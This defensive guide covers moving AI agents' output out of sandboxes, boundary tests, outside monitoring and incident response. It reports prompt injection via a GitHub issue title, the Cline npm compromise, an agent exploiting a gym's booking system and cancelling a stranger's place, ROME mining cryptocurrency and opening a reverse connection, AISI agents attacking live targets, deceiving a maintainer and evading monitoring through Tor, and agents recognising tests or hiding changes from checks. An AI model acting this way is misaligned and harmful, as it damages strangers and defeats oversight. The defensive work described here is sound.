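An agent's work, such as a bug fix or a report, has to leave the sandbox before anyone can use it. Code that an agent wrote inside a sandbox usually runs outside it later, with the full rights of whoever starts it. A hostile line that could touch only one folder inside the sandbox may then be able to read the developer's SSH keys, even though nothing attacked the sandbox.

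NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance does not cover inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA considers the user's responsibility. Users therefore need their own procedure for bringing work out of isolation.

### Files that run later on the host

Several kinds of file can start commands that nobody chose to run. They deserve more suspicion than the program code an agent was asked to change, which is where reviewers naturally look.

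Build scripts contain the commands that turn source code into a working program. In a JavaScript project, for example, `package.json` lists the packages the project needs and can include a `postinstall` command, which the package manager runs after every installation. Tests are programs too, so running them executes any code the agent put in them.

Configuration files for editors and shells are easier to overlook. An editor's settings can start a program when someone opens the project. NVIDIA adds that altered settings for Git or the download tool curl can redirect private data to an attacker, and that a fake copy of `python` in the right folder can run in place of the real one. The sandbox's write limits protect most of these files on the host, but an operator who copies a whole home folder out of a virtual machine also copies any altered versions in it.

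Git keeps its hooks in a hidden folder, which is copied when somebody copies the project folder by hand but not when they download the project with Git. Coding agents also have hooks, and the settings for these may be stored among the ordinary project files, in which case both methods copy them. According to NVIDIA, one malicious hook configuration can affect everyone who downloads the repository.

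Dependencies are hard to review because one added line can bring in thousands of lines of a stranger's code. A lock file lists the exact versions and checksums (short codes that change if a file changes), but it is often so long that reviewers skip it.

Another agent may read a document and follow instructions in it, even though the document can't run by itself. This lets a prompt injection pass from a confined agent to one with more access. Standing instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` are the most direct route, because the agent reads them in every session. Mistakes can spread the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical chain of agents in which one invents a result and the next ones accept it as true. They recommend strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another. One such control is to pass only a fixed set of values, such as a number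 or a yes or no, instead of free text.

### A transfer procedure, worked on one change

Suppose the developer with the online shop had an agent fix a rounding error on the checkout page. The agent worked in a virtual machine on its own copy of the project. It changed 11 lines in `checkout.js`, wrote a new test, and added a script that downloads a table of tax rates. It also added one line to `package.json`, a `postinstall` entry that runs the new script after every installation.

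None of this has to be malicious, since an up-to-date tax table would help with rounding. But if the developer copied the folder to her laptop and installed the packages as usual, the script would run under her account. Anyone who later gained control of the site that supplies the table might also be able to use it to harm her.

1. **Export only the changed files.** She has Git write the changes to a patch, a text file that lists the lines added and removed. She does this inside the virtual machine, because Git settings in the agent's copy could start other programs on her laptop. The patch leaves behind the downloaded packages, Git's hooks and anything the agent compiled. She rejects it if it contains program files she cannot read, or links to places outside the project.
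2. **Review the difference.** She reads the patch in a plain text viewer and starts with the configuration, because one line there can matter more than a hundred in `checkout.js`. A small program can flag build files, lock files, editor settings and agent instructions, provided the agent cannot edit the list it uses. The `postinstall` line stands out at once. She removes it, has the agent download the tax table once inside its sandbox, and adds the table to the project as plain data that she can check.
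3. **Rebuild from clean sources.** She starts a second sandbox, fetches the project from her code server and applies the corrected patch. She then installs the packages listed in the lock file with installation scripts switched off. A few packages need their scripts to work, and she can allow those by name.
4. **Run the tests in the second sandbox.** It has no credentials, and its network is closed once the packages are in place. She runs the old tests in their original form as well as the new one, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.
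5. **Have a person approve the merge.** Merging adds the change to the main version of the code. The agent's login can upload only to a separate branch, and her approval covers exactly the version she read. If the agent uploads another change afterwards, the approval lapses.
6. **Keep publishing keys away from the agent.** A separate release job holds the key, builds the shop from the main version and puts it online. The agent cannot edit the job or write to any storage it uses.

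For a patch this small, the procedure might take 15 minutes. It works less well on a patch of 3,000 lines, which few people will read properly. The developer should ask for smaller changes instead of approving something she has only skimmed. Even a careful reader can miss a well-hidden flaw, so it is sensible to keep running the shop in a sandbox while she works on it. She can still view the checkout page in her normal browser without running the project's code under her own account.

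NVIDIA wants the operating system to block agents from changing any application's configuration files, even with the user's approval, so that a person has to make every change by hand. This is a good rule for editor settings, hooks and agent instructions, because bug fixes rarely need to change them. It seems too strict for `package.json`, because many ordinary tasks require a new package, and someone copying the agent's line by hand may not read it any more carefully than a line in a patch.

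### The Cline compromise

The last step failed at Cline, which distributes its coding assistant through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's own account of the failure.

In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job in which Claude read each new bug report on GitHub and responded to it. The job gave Claude a shell, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. An outsider could therefore put instructions in a report's title that led Claude to run their commands. Rizwan concludes that this setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

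The agent's job ran in a temporary environment without the publishing keys, and it could read the project's code but not change it. However, it shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later jobs, with the job that published a new version every night. An attacker who controlled the agent's job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then leave altered ones under the names the nightly job would look up. The nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing keys. According to The Hacker News (2026), the nightly keys carried the same rights as those for full releases.

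Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on it until he published it on 9 February. The developers then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing the keys, but they deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, although the exposed token still worked. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

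The package differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added `postinstall` line that installed the agent OpenClaw. It stayed available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the script did not start it, but a similar line could have installed software that steals passwords.

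How the intruder got the token is less certain. Rizwan says an attacker could plant the title, but doesn't say that anyone did. The Hacker News reports it as fact, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says it "reportedly" happened. Rizwan does credit Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, which makes the cache the most likely route.

If so, reviewing code changes would not have helped, because the attacker did not need to change the project's source code. A clean rebuild would have helped, because the nightly job would have ignored files left by another job. Cline no longer uses caches in any job that handles publishing keys. OpenAI's test agents exploited a similar weakness when they left files for one another on a shared package server.

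Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. GitHub now verifies the identity of the release job each time it runs, and npm accepts the package on that basis, so there is no stored token to steal. This would not stop an attacker who took over the release job itself, which is why Cline also had to remove the cache. Each new version comes with a signed record that links it to a particular job and version of the source code. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, advises users to watch for packages that normally have such a record but suddenly lack one.

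Two habits would have helped whichever route the attack took. The first is testing an old key after replacing it to make sure it no longer works, which Cline now requires. The second is installing packages with installation scripts switched off, which would have stopped version 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw.

### Moving files off a closed network

On a closed network with no route out, someone has to carry the patch out by hand. It usually passes through a transfer station, a computer that is connected to no network and used only to check files in transit.

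1. A person, not the agent, copies the patch from an export folder onto a disc or memory stick reserved for this purpose.
2. At the station, the operator opens it as read-only and rejects any file type that is not on a short list. Encrypted archives should never be on the list, because the station cannot look inside them.
3. The station scans the file for malicious software and shows it as plain text. The operator reads it for passwords, customer data and anything else that should stay inside.
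4. The operator copies the approved file to a second disc or stick, and records its name, its checksum and who approved it.
5. The recipient checks the checksum against the record, then reviews and rebuilds the change as usual.

The second disc or stick matters because a memory stick has its own firmware, which can be altered to make the stick act as a keyboard and type commands. A stick that has been in an agent's machine should never go into an office computer. Write-once discs avoid this problem and leave a permanent copy of what went out, though many computers no longer have a drive for them. The USB ports on the agents' machines should be disabled, except the one used for exports.

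Scanning is the weakest of these checks. Scanners mostly recognise known hostile programs and would be unlikely to flag one new line in `package.json`. The scanning station also handles every suspect file in the building, so it needs to be rebuilt regularly from a clean copy.

If the network holds secrets, even a harmless-looking file can leak them. A program can hide data in the spacing of a text or the colours of a picture, which is another of Lampson's covert channels. Small plain-text files can hide little, and reformatting them at the station removes some of any hidden data. The remaining risk is low for a 60-line patch, but a folder of a thousand images is much harder to clear, and the operator may have to keep it inside.

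### Harm through permitted actions

Some of an agent's work produces no file to inspect because the result is a change on someone else's website. In August 2026, Australian media reported an incident that began with a gym class and that Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian company, had asked his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Claude, to book gym classes that filled up quickly. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the agent found weak access controls in the gym's booking software and reserved places long before booking was due to open. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether he could move up. The agent tried cancelling the first person's place on the list, and the software allowed it. When Bird told the agent to undo this, it replied that it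 could not add the person back.

The evidence is mainly Bird's account and his messages with the agent. Information Age, a technology news site, notes that many people were sceptical because his employer sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took the report seriously enough to publish advice the next day, though it cites the news coverage rather than its own investigation. The case is useful even if some details are wrong, because nothing in it is technically difficult.

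As with Yue's inbox and Grigorev's database, a sandbox would not have stopped the agent, because it needed the gym's website for its task and the harm happened on the gym's server. Checking the agent's output files would not have revealed the harm either.

Limits on actions could have stopped it. The strongest is to give the agent a small booking tool instead of general access to the site. The tool keeps Bird's login, offers a few fixed actions and puts his own member number into every request. The agent cannot cancel a stranger's place if the tool has no way to name a stranger. The rules might look like this:

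| Action | Who could lose by it | Can the user undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up classes and the user's place in the queue | Nobody | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Book a class within the gym's normal booking period | Others who want the place | Yes, by cancelling | Allow, up to a set number a week |
| Cancel the user's own booking | The user | Not if the class is full | Ask the user |
| Book before the period opens | Other members | Yes, but perhaps only after others have missed the place | The tool refuses |
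| Change another member's booking | That member | No | The tool does not offer it |

The table follows advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, possible impact and whether anyone can reverse them. They also recommend that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agent in this case described the cancellation as a test, so it might not have asked for approval if the decision had been its own.

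The tool should also write the approval request, using the action it is about to send, so that the user reads "cancel another member's place". If the model writes it, the user may see "move up the waiting list" and agree. Bird had also asked a question that the agent could answer without changing anything. An agent that can only read until the user explicitly asks for a change could have replied that it had found no permitted way to move up.

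Building a tool for every website is a lot of work. It is easier to let the agent use only the buttons on a site's ordinary pages, with the login kept in a browser that the agent's shell cannot reach. The gym's pages probably had no button for removing another member, since the flaw was in the interface that programs use to send requests to the booking system. This approach protects less than a dedicated tool, because the pages may offer other actions that the user would regret.

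Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the newest models from leading companies usually refuse to behave this way. He may be right, and using a better model is easier than building tools. But Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio argues that security can no longer depend only on whether an AI understands what is appropriate. Kay's argument is stronger when a mistake harms a stranger, who had no say in which model the user chose.

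The gym's software supplier could have prevented this by checking that each cancellation came from the member who held the place. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University told Information Age that there were reportedly no such checks. A user cannot test every website for such flaws before letting an agent use it, and trying to may be illegal. Where no restricted tool exists, the agent can find the class and fill in the form, and the user can submit it.

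## Testing the isolation and noticing when it fails

A sandbox's settings show what its owner intended, but the sandbox may behave differently. The owner can test it by attempting a few forbidden actions from inside and checking that they fail. The four tests below are harmless and take perhaps 15 minutes the first time.

### Four boundary tests

| Test, run from inside the sandbox | Expected result | What any other result means |
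|---|---|---|
| Read a dummy secret, which is a file with an invented password, stored outside the permitted folders | An error, and none of the file's text | The agent can read real secrets stored in the same place |
| Write an empty file to a folder outside the project | No new file on the host, even if the sandbox shows one in its own copy of that folder | The agent can alter or delete files there |
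| Connect to a harmless website that is not on the allowlist | The connection fails, while a listed site still works | The agent can send data out |
| List the devices | Only the devices that the task needs, plus the virtual ones that the sandbox supplies | The agent may be able to use or reconfigure the extra hardware |

The secret has to be fake because an agent that reads it will send its text to the model's server. *Position* (2026), a paper on keeping agents controllable, has good examples in its experiments with OpenClaw: invented cloud keys, a list of made-up passwords and a fake private key. The researchers put these in the agent's working folder to simulate the risks of real use. For a boundary test, the fake file should go beside the real secrets, for instance in the folder that holds the SSH keys.

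Each action should first succeed outside the sandbox. Otherwise a misspelt file name or a website that is down produces the expected error, and the owner wrongly concludes that the barrier works.

The error also has to come from the sandbox, not the model. A model asked to open `passwords.txt` may decline, which leaves the sandbox untested. The owner should therefore type the commands into the sandbox's own shell, or at least read their raw output instead of the agent's summary. The agent's built-in file tools need a separate test, since in Claude Code the sandbox does not cover them.

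The network test should include attempts to reach the blocked site by name and by numerical address, over both IPv4 and IPv6. How quickly an attempt fails can indicate which layer stopped it. According to Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, the default sandbox of Codex CLI on Linux blocks the system call that opens a connection. The command should therefore fail at once. If it waits a long time before failing, it has probably got past the sandbox and been stopped by a firewall further out, which would mean that the sandbox isn't working even though the data stayed inside.

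On a larger system, the forbidden addresses include those that control the sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives a set of rules for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a cluster of machines. The rules let an agent contact only the name-lookup service, a gateway that mediates its requests and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model's server. The agent has no route to the server that manages the cluster, so an attempt to contact it should fail, as with any other forbidden address.

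A log can record a forbidden command even when the sandbox did not block it. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of OpenClaw, the sandbox was a designated folder. During baseline testing, the researchers logged attempts to reach outside it through shell commands but did not block them, so that they could observe the agent's natural behaviour. Someone who copied this set-up and looked only at the log would see every forbidden command recorded, but might not notice that the commands had worked.

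The owner should repeat the tests after every change, such as an update to the agent or the operating system, a newly shared folder, or a new site on the allowlist. A short script can run them at the start of each session and keep the agent from starting if a result is unexpected. After a network change, the owner should also switch off the proxy and confirm that the sandbox loses its connection.

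The script should run in a fresh copy of the sandbox, before the agent starts. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training agents that have administrator rights inside a gVisor sandbox, explains why later checks are unreliable. They use tools such as `find` and the shell, which an agent could have replaced with versions that hide its changes. Comparing the tools' checksums doesn't solve this, because the tool that computes them is in the same sandbox and could also have been replaced. Uploading a clean checking program doesn't help either, since the agent controls the shell that runs it and can restore the original files during the check. The project therefore treats everything inside the sandbox as untrusted and keeps its rules for outgoing traffic where nothing inside can change them.

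### Asking an agent to describe its sandbox

A sandbox can pass all four tests and still reveal a lot about its owner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform and asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first the agent could reach only internal proxies to language models. The findings below come from AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*. Most of the countermeasures come from Pignati (2026), *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping*, published by the security company NeuralTrust.

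| What the agent inferred | Where it found the clue | What AISI changed |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's name | Domain names in network settings and certificates | Hid the internal addresses behind a proxy, then blocked direct connections |
| An employee's full name | A username in the name-lookup settings | Replaced the settings with generic ones |
| The cloud provider and type of hardware | Hardware identifiers and version numbers | No reported change |
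| How the institute routes and authorises requests to models | The agent's own configuration files | Gave the agent dummy keys, which a proxy replaced with real ones |
| A timeline of the institute's research | The names of over a thousand customised models, returned by a single request | Blocked requests for anything except generated text |

AISI made these changes in rounds, and after each round the agent found another way to recover some of the same information. Hiding the internal addresses, for example, did not help because the agent could still connect directly to the services behind them and read AISI's name in their certificates.

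The agent only read files and made requests that its permissions allowed. It did not exploit a software flaw or leave its container. It searched because AISI told it to, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would do this during other work. Any operator can use the same request as a fifth test, then remove any information the agent does not need. What the agent finds hardly matters for a hobby website, but matters more if the agent also uses outside websites. AISI points out that the agent could include these details in its requests, whether through prompt injection or its own reasoning.

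Evaluators have another problem because the agent concluded that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave differently or deliberately perform badly. AISI doubts that removing every clue would solve this, since an unusually empty computer is itself a sign of a test. Good behaviour in a test environment may therefore not carry over to ordinary work.

### What a clean record proves

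Suppose an agent has completed 300 runs with no recorded isolation failure. If every run has the same chance *p* of a failure, and no run affects another, then the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approximately 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 runs. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

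For 300 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is 1%, so the isolation could still fail about 20 times in 2,000 runs. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 runs, an operator needs 30,000 clean runs. This is feasible if each run takes a minute, but if each run takes a day, a single agent would need about 82 years.

A file permission normally gives the same result every time, so repeating a boundary test on it 300 times provides little more information than running it once and does not count as 300 trials. Each trial has to be a separate run in which the agent could act differently. The runs also have to be independent, which they are not if one agent can leave files or messages for the next.

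The record includes only the failures that somebody noticed. If monitoring detects half of them, the true failure rate could still be about 2% after 300 clean runs. Runs that end in an error may also hide failures. *Avalon-M1* warns that if grading stopped with an error whenever one of its own protective barriers failed, an agent could disable the barrier and turn every grade into an error. Instead of discarding such runs, it is safer to count them as failures until somebody has explained the errors.

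The estimate applies only to one combination of model, task and barrier. A stronger model may exploit a flaw that was already there. A newer model saturated Marchand and colleagues' container benchmark within two months, so a clean record from older models would have been accurate but no longer useful.

An agent may have reason to try different things when its task changes. An agent that corrects a manual may never attempt to use the internet, but the same agent may look for a connection when it has to build a program and a package is missing. Hundreds of clean runs on manuals are almost no evidence of how it will behave then. The count of clean runs should therefore restart from zero after a change of model or task. The old record is worth keeping, because a failure in it may point to a weakness that remains.

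### Monitoring from outside the sandbox

A record is only useful if the agent cannot change it. The firewall or proxy should log every connection, including refused ones, with the time, the destination, the amount of data and the sandbox it came from. The contents are usually encrypted, but an unfamiliar destination or an unusually large upload is often enough to prompt a closer look.

Logs of the agent's actions should also be kept outside the sandbox. The training system in *Avalon-M1* records every tool call there, so a search of those records can reveal changes to system folders even if the agent has hidden them from checks inside the sandbox. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of tests for agents, runs practice services, such as a simulated email system, outside the agent's container. These services log every request they receive, so the evidence does not depend on the agent's account of what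 it did. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) instead runs its practice services inside the container, which lets it switch off the container's network completely, but an agent with enough rights there might be able to alter the services' logs. That risk may be acceptable in a test of ordinary office tasks, but outside logs are better for a test of hacking ability.

The logs should go immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but does not let the agent's side change or delete old ones. *Claw-Eval* resets its service logs between runs, so anyone who copies this setup and wants a long-term record has to save the logs before each reset.

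It is better to start with a few alerts that someone will investigate than with hundreds that everyone ignores. These are good candidates:

- a connection, or an attempted one, to an address that is not on the allowlist
- an attempt to log in with one of the dummy credentials, which nobody has a legitimate reason to use
- a sudden run of refused actions
- a change in the list of devices, or in the hardware settings recorded as a baseline
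- silence from a log that normally receives entries every few minutes.

Each alert has to reach a person who is allowed to stop the run. OpenAI's missed warnings show that an alert may achieve little without a rule for stopping.

The means of stopping an agent must not depend on the agent. The model may ignore a message asking it to stop, and the harness may already have started programs that keep running without it. The operator should be able to stop the virtual machine from the host, block its traffic at the firewall and cancel its credentials. An automatic time limit also helps, and the default in *ClawEnvKit* is 300 seconds. The operator should also test the shutdown during an ordinary run and measure how long it takes, because a forgotten password or a missing permission is easier to fix then than during an emergency.

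Afterwards, the operator should replace the environment instead of trying to clean it. *SeClaw* (2026), which tests agents for security problems, creates a new container for every run and destroys it at the end so that nothing left behind can affect the next run. The operator must also keep the container image where no agent can write to it, because any change an agent made to the image would appear in every new container.

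### Two failures that network monitoring revealed

#### ROME's mining and outbound connection

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers affiliated with Alibaba trained ROME, a model for agents that write and run code. During reinforcement learning, the model worked on tasks in sandboxes on Alibaba's cloud. The cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

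The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, probably caused by a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. They also found in the model's logs that it had started the relevant commands.

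The agent had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training. It had also opened a connection from a cloud server to an outside address that would let the computer there send commands back in. Because the connection started from inside, filters on incoming traffic would not have stopped it. Nobody had prompted the agent to mine or to open the connection, and its tasks did not require either.

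The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic. The evidence is weaker for the paper's explanation that the behaviour arose as a side effect of reinforcement learning. The account does not include the logs or the number of affected episodes, so outsiders cannot look for other causes or judge how common the behaviour was.

#### The UK institute's July runs

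In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

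In the worst case, shown in a diagram reproduced by Willison (2026), Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it and that alert people, not a technical barrier, prevented it.

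AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, on the morning of 28 July. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found the malicious code proposal. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July.

#### How the detections differed

In both cases, general network monitoring gave the first warning, before anyone had noticed a problem in the agents' own records. The firewall in the ROME case had rules about which traffic was allowed, so forbidden connections were easy to spot, even though the researchers misinterpreted them at first. AISI's agents were allowed to use the internet, and posting on GitHub looks much like ordinary web use. The alert came because an agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Without those restrictions, the run might well have continued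 for longer.

AISI found the cause faster because its staff went straight to the agent's transcript. The ROME researchers had to match two sets of timestamps after the violations had recurred several times. Labelling every connection in the firewall's log with the run that made it would save most of this work.

A boundary test would not have warned AISI, since the internet was supposed to be reachable. The rule was too permissive. Willison found it surprising that AISI ran these agents without any network sandboxing, but found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them. This is fair for internet use, which the prompt did not restrict, but less convincing for the choice of targets. OpenAI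 reports that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, so an agent had some reason to treat a stranger's software project as off limits.

#### AISI's list of contributing factors

- The agent pursued its goal persistently, and deceiving people was one of the routes it found.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope. AISI adds that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.
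- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough.
- Nobody had specifically told the agent not to make use of the open internet or to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI's longer technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards. AISI may also have encouraged the agents' persistence. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, the system prompt included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

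The third factor is the most useful for other operators, because restricting the network works regardless of why the agent acts as it does. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It will also require a justification each time someone wants to give agents internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

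The results for each model show how little a short clean record proves. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs, but this doesn't show that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. If they had the same failure rate of about 3%, they would still complete 44 clean runs by chance more than a quarter of the time. The 3/*n* bound for the five together is about 7%, and they averaged only about nine runs each, so the record shows very little about any one of them.

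The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub login token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible.

### The first hour of incident response

AISI ended all the runs and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of the alert. Later that day it disabled access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law. A smaller organisation can aim for the same speed if it has agreed on the steps in advance. The times below are rough, and two people can do some of the work in parallel.

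1. **Minutes 0 to 5: cut the connection.** Whoever receives the alert blocks the sandbox's traffic at the firewall or unplugs the network cable. They do not need to know the cause first. A false alarm costs some lost work, while an agent that is attacking a stranger does more harm every minute.
2. **Minutes 5 to 15: pause the agent and keep the evidence.** The operator pauses the virtual machine from the host and saves a snapshot of its disk and memory. Switching it off would erase the memory. Any automatic clean-up has to stop as well, because a system that destroys each container after its run would also destroy the evidence.
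3. **Minutes 15 to 30: cancel credentials.** Stolen keys continue to work after the sandbox has lost its connection. The operator cancels every key that the agent could have read, from a computer that it could not reach, and checks that the old keys no longer work.
4. **Minutes 30 to 45: stop related runs.** Other agents may have the same model, settings or shared storage. They should stop too, even if they have not triggered an alert.
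5. **Minutes 45 to 60: work out who else is affected.** The firewall's log shows which outside addresses the agent contacted. The operator warns their owners, even if the details are still uncertain, and lists any accounts or files that the agent created elsewhere. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left there.

Staff should discuss the incident by phone if the agent could have reached the organisation's email or messaging system. One person should write down each decision and its time, since these notes will later help to distinguish the agent's actions from the staff's response.

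The full investigation takes much longer. Over the following days, AISI's researchers reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages according to NeuralTrust. OpenAI did not hear from AISI about its model until 3 August, six days after the alert. A company that supplies a model can look for the same behaviour elsewhere, so it is worth telling the company even before the review is complete.

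Restarting should wait until someone has found and removed the cause. The operator then rebuilds the sandbox from the clean image, issues new credentials and reruns the boundary tests, adding one for the route the agent used.

On a personal laptop, the owner can turn off the Wi-Fi, unplug any network cable and close the agent, then check for programs that it left running. If the agent worked in a virtual machine, pausing the machine keeps more evidence. The owner should cancel the exposed keys from a phone or another computer, and copy the project folder and the agent's session log to a separate disk before doing anything else with the folder.
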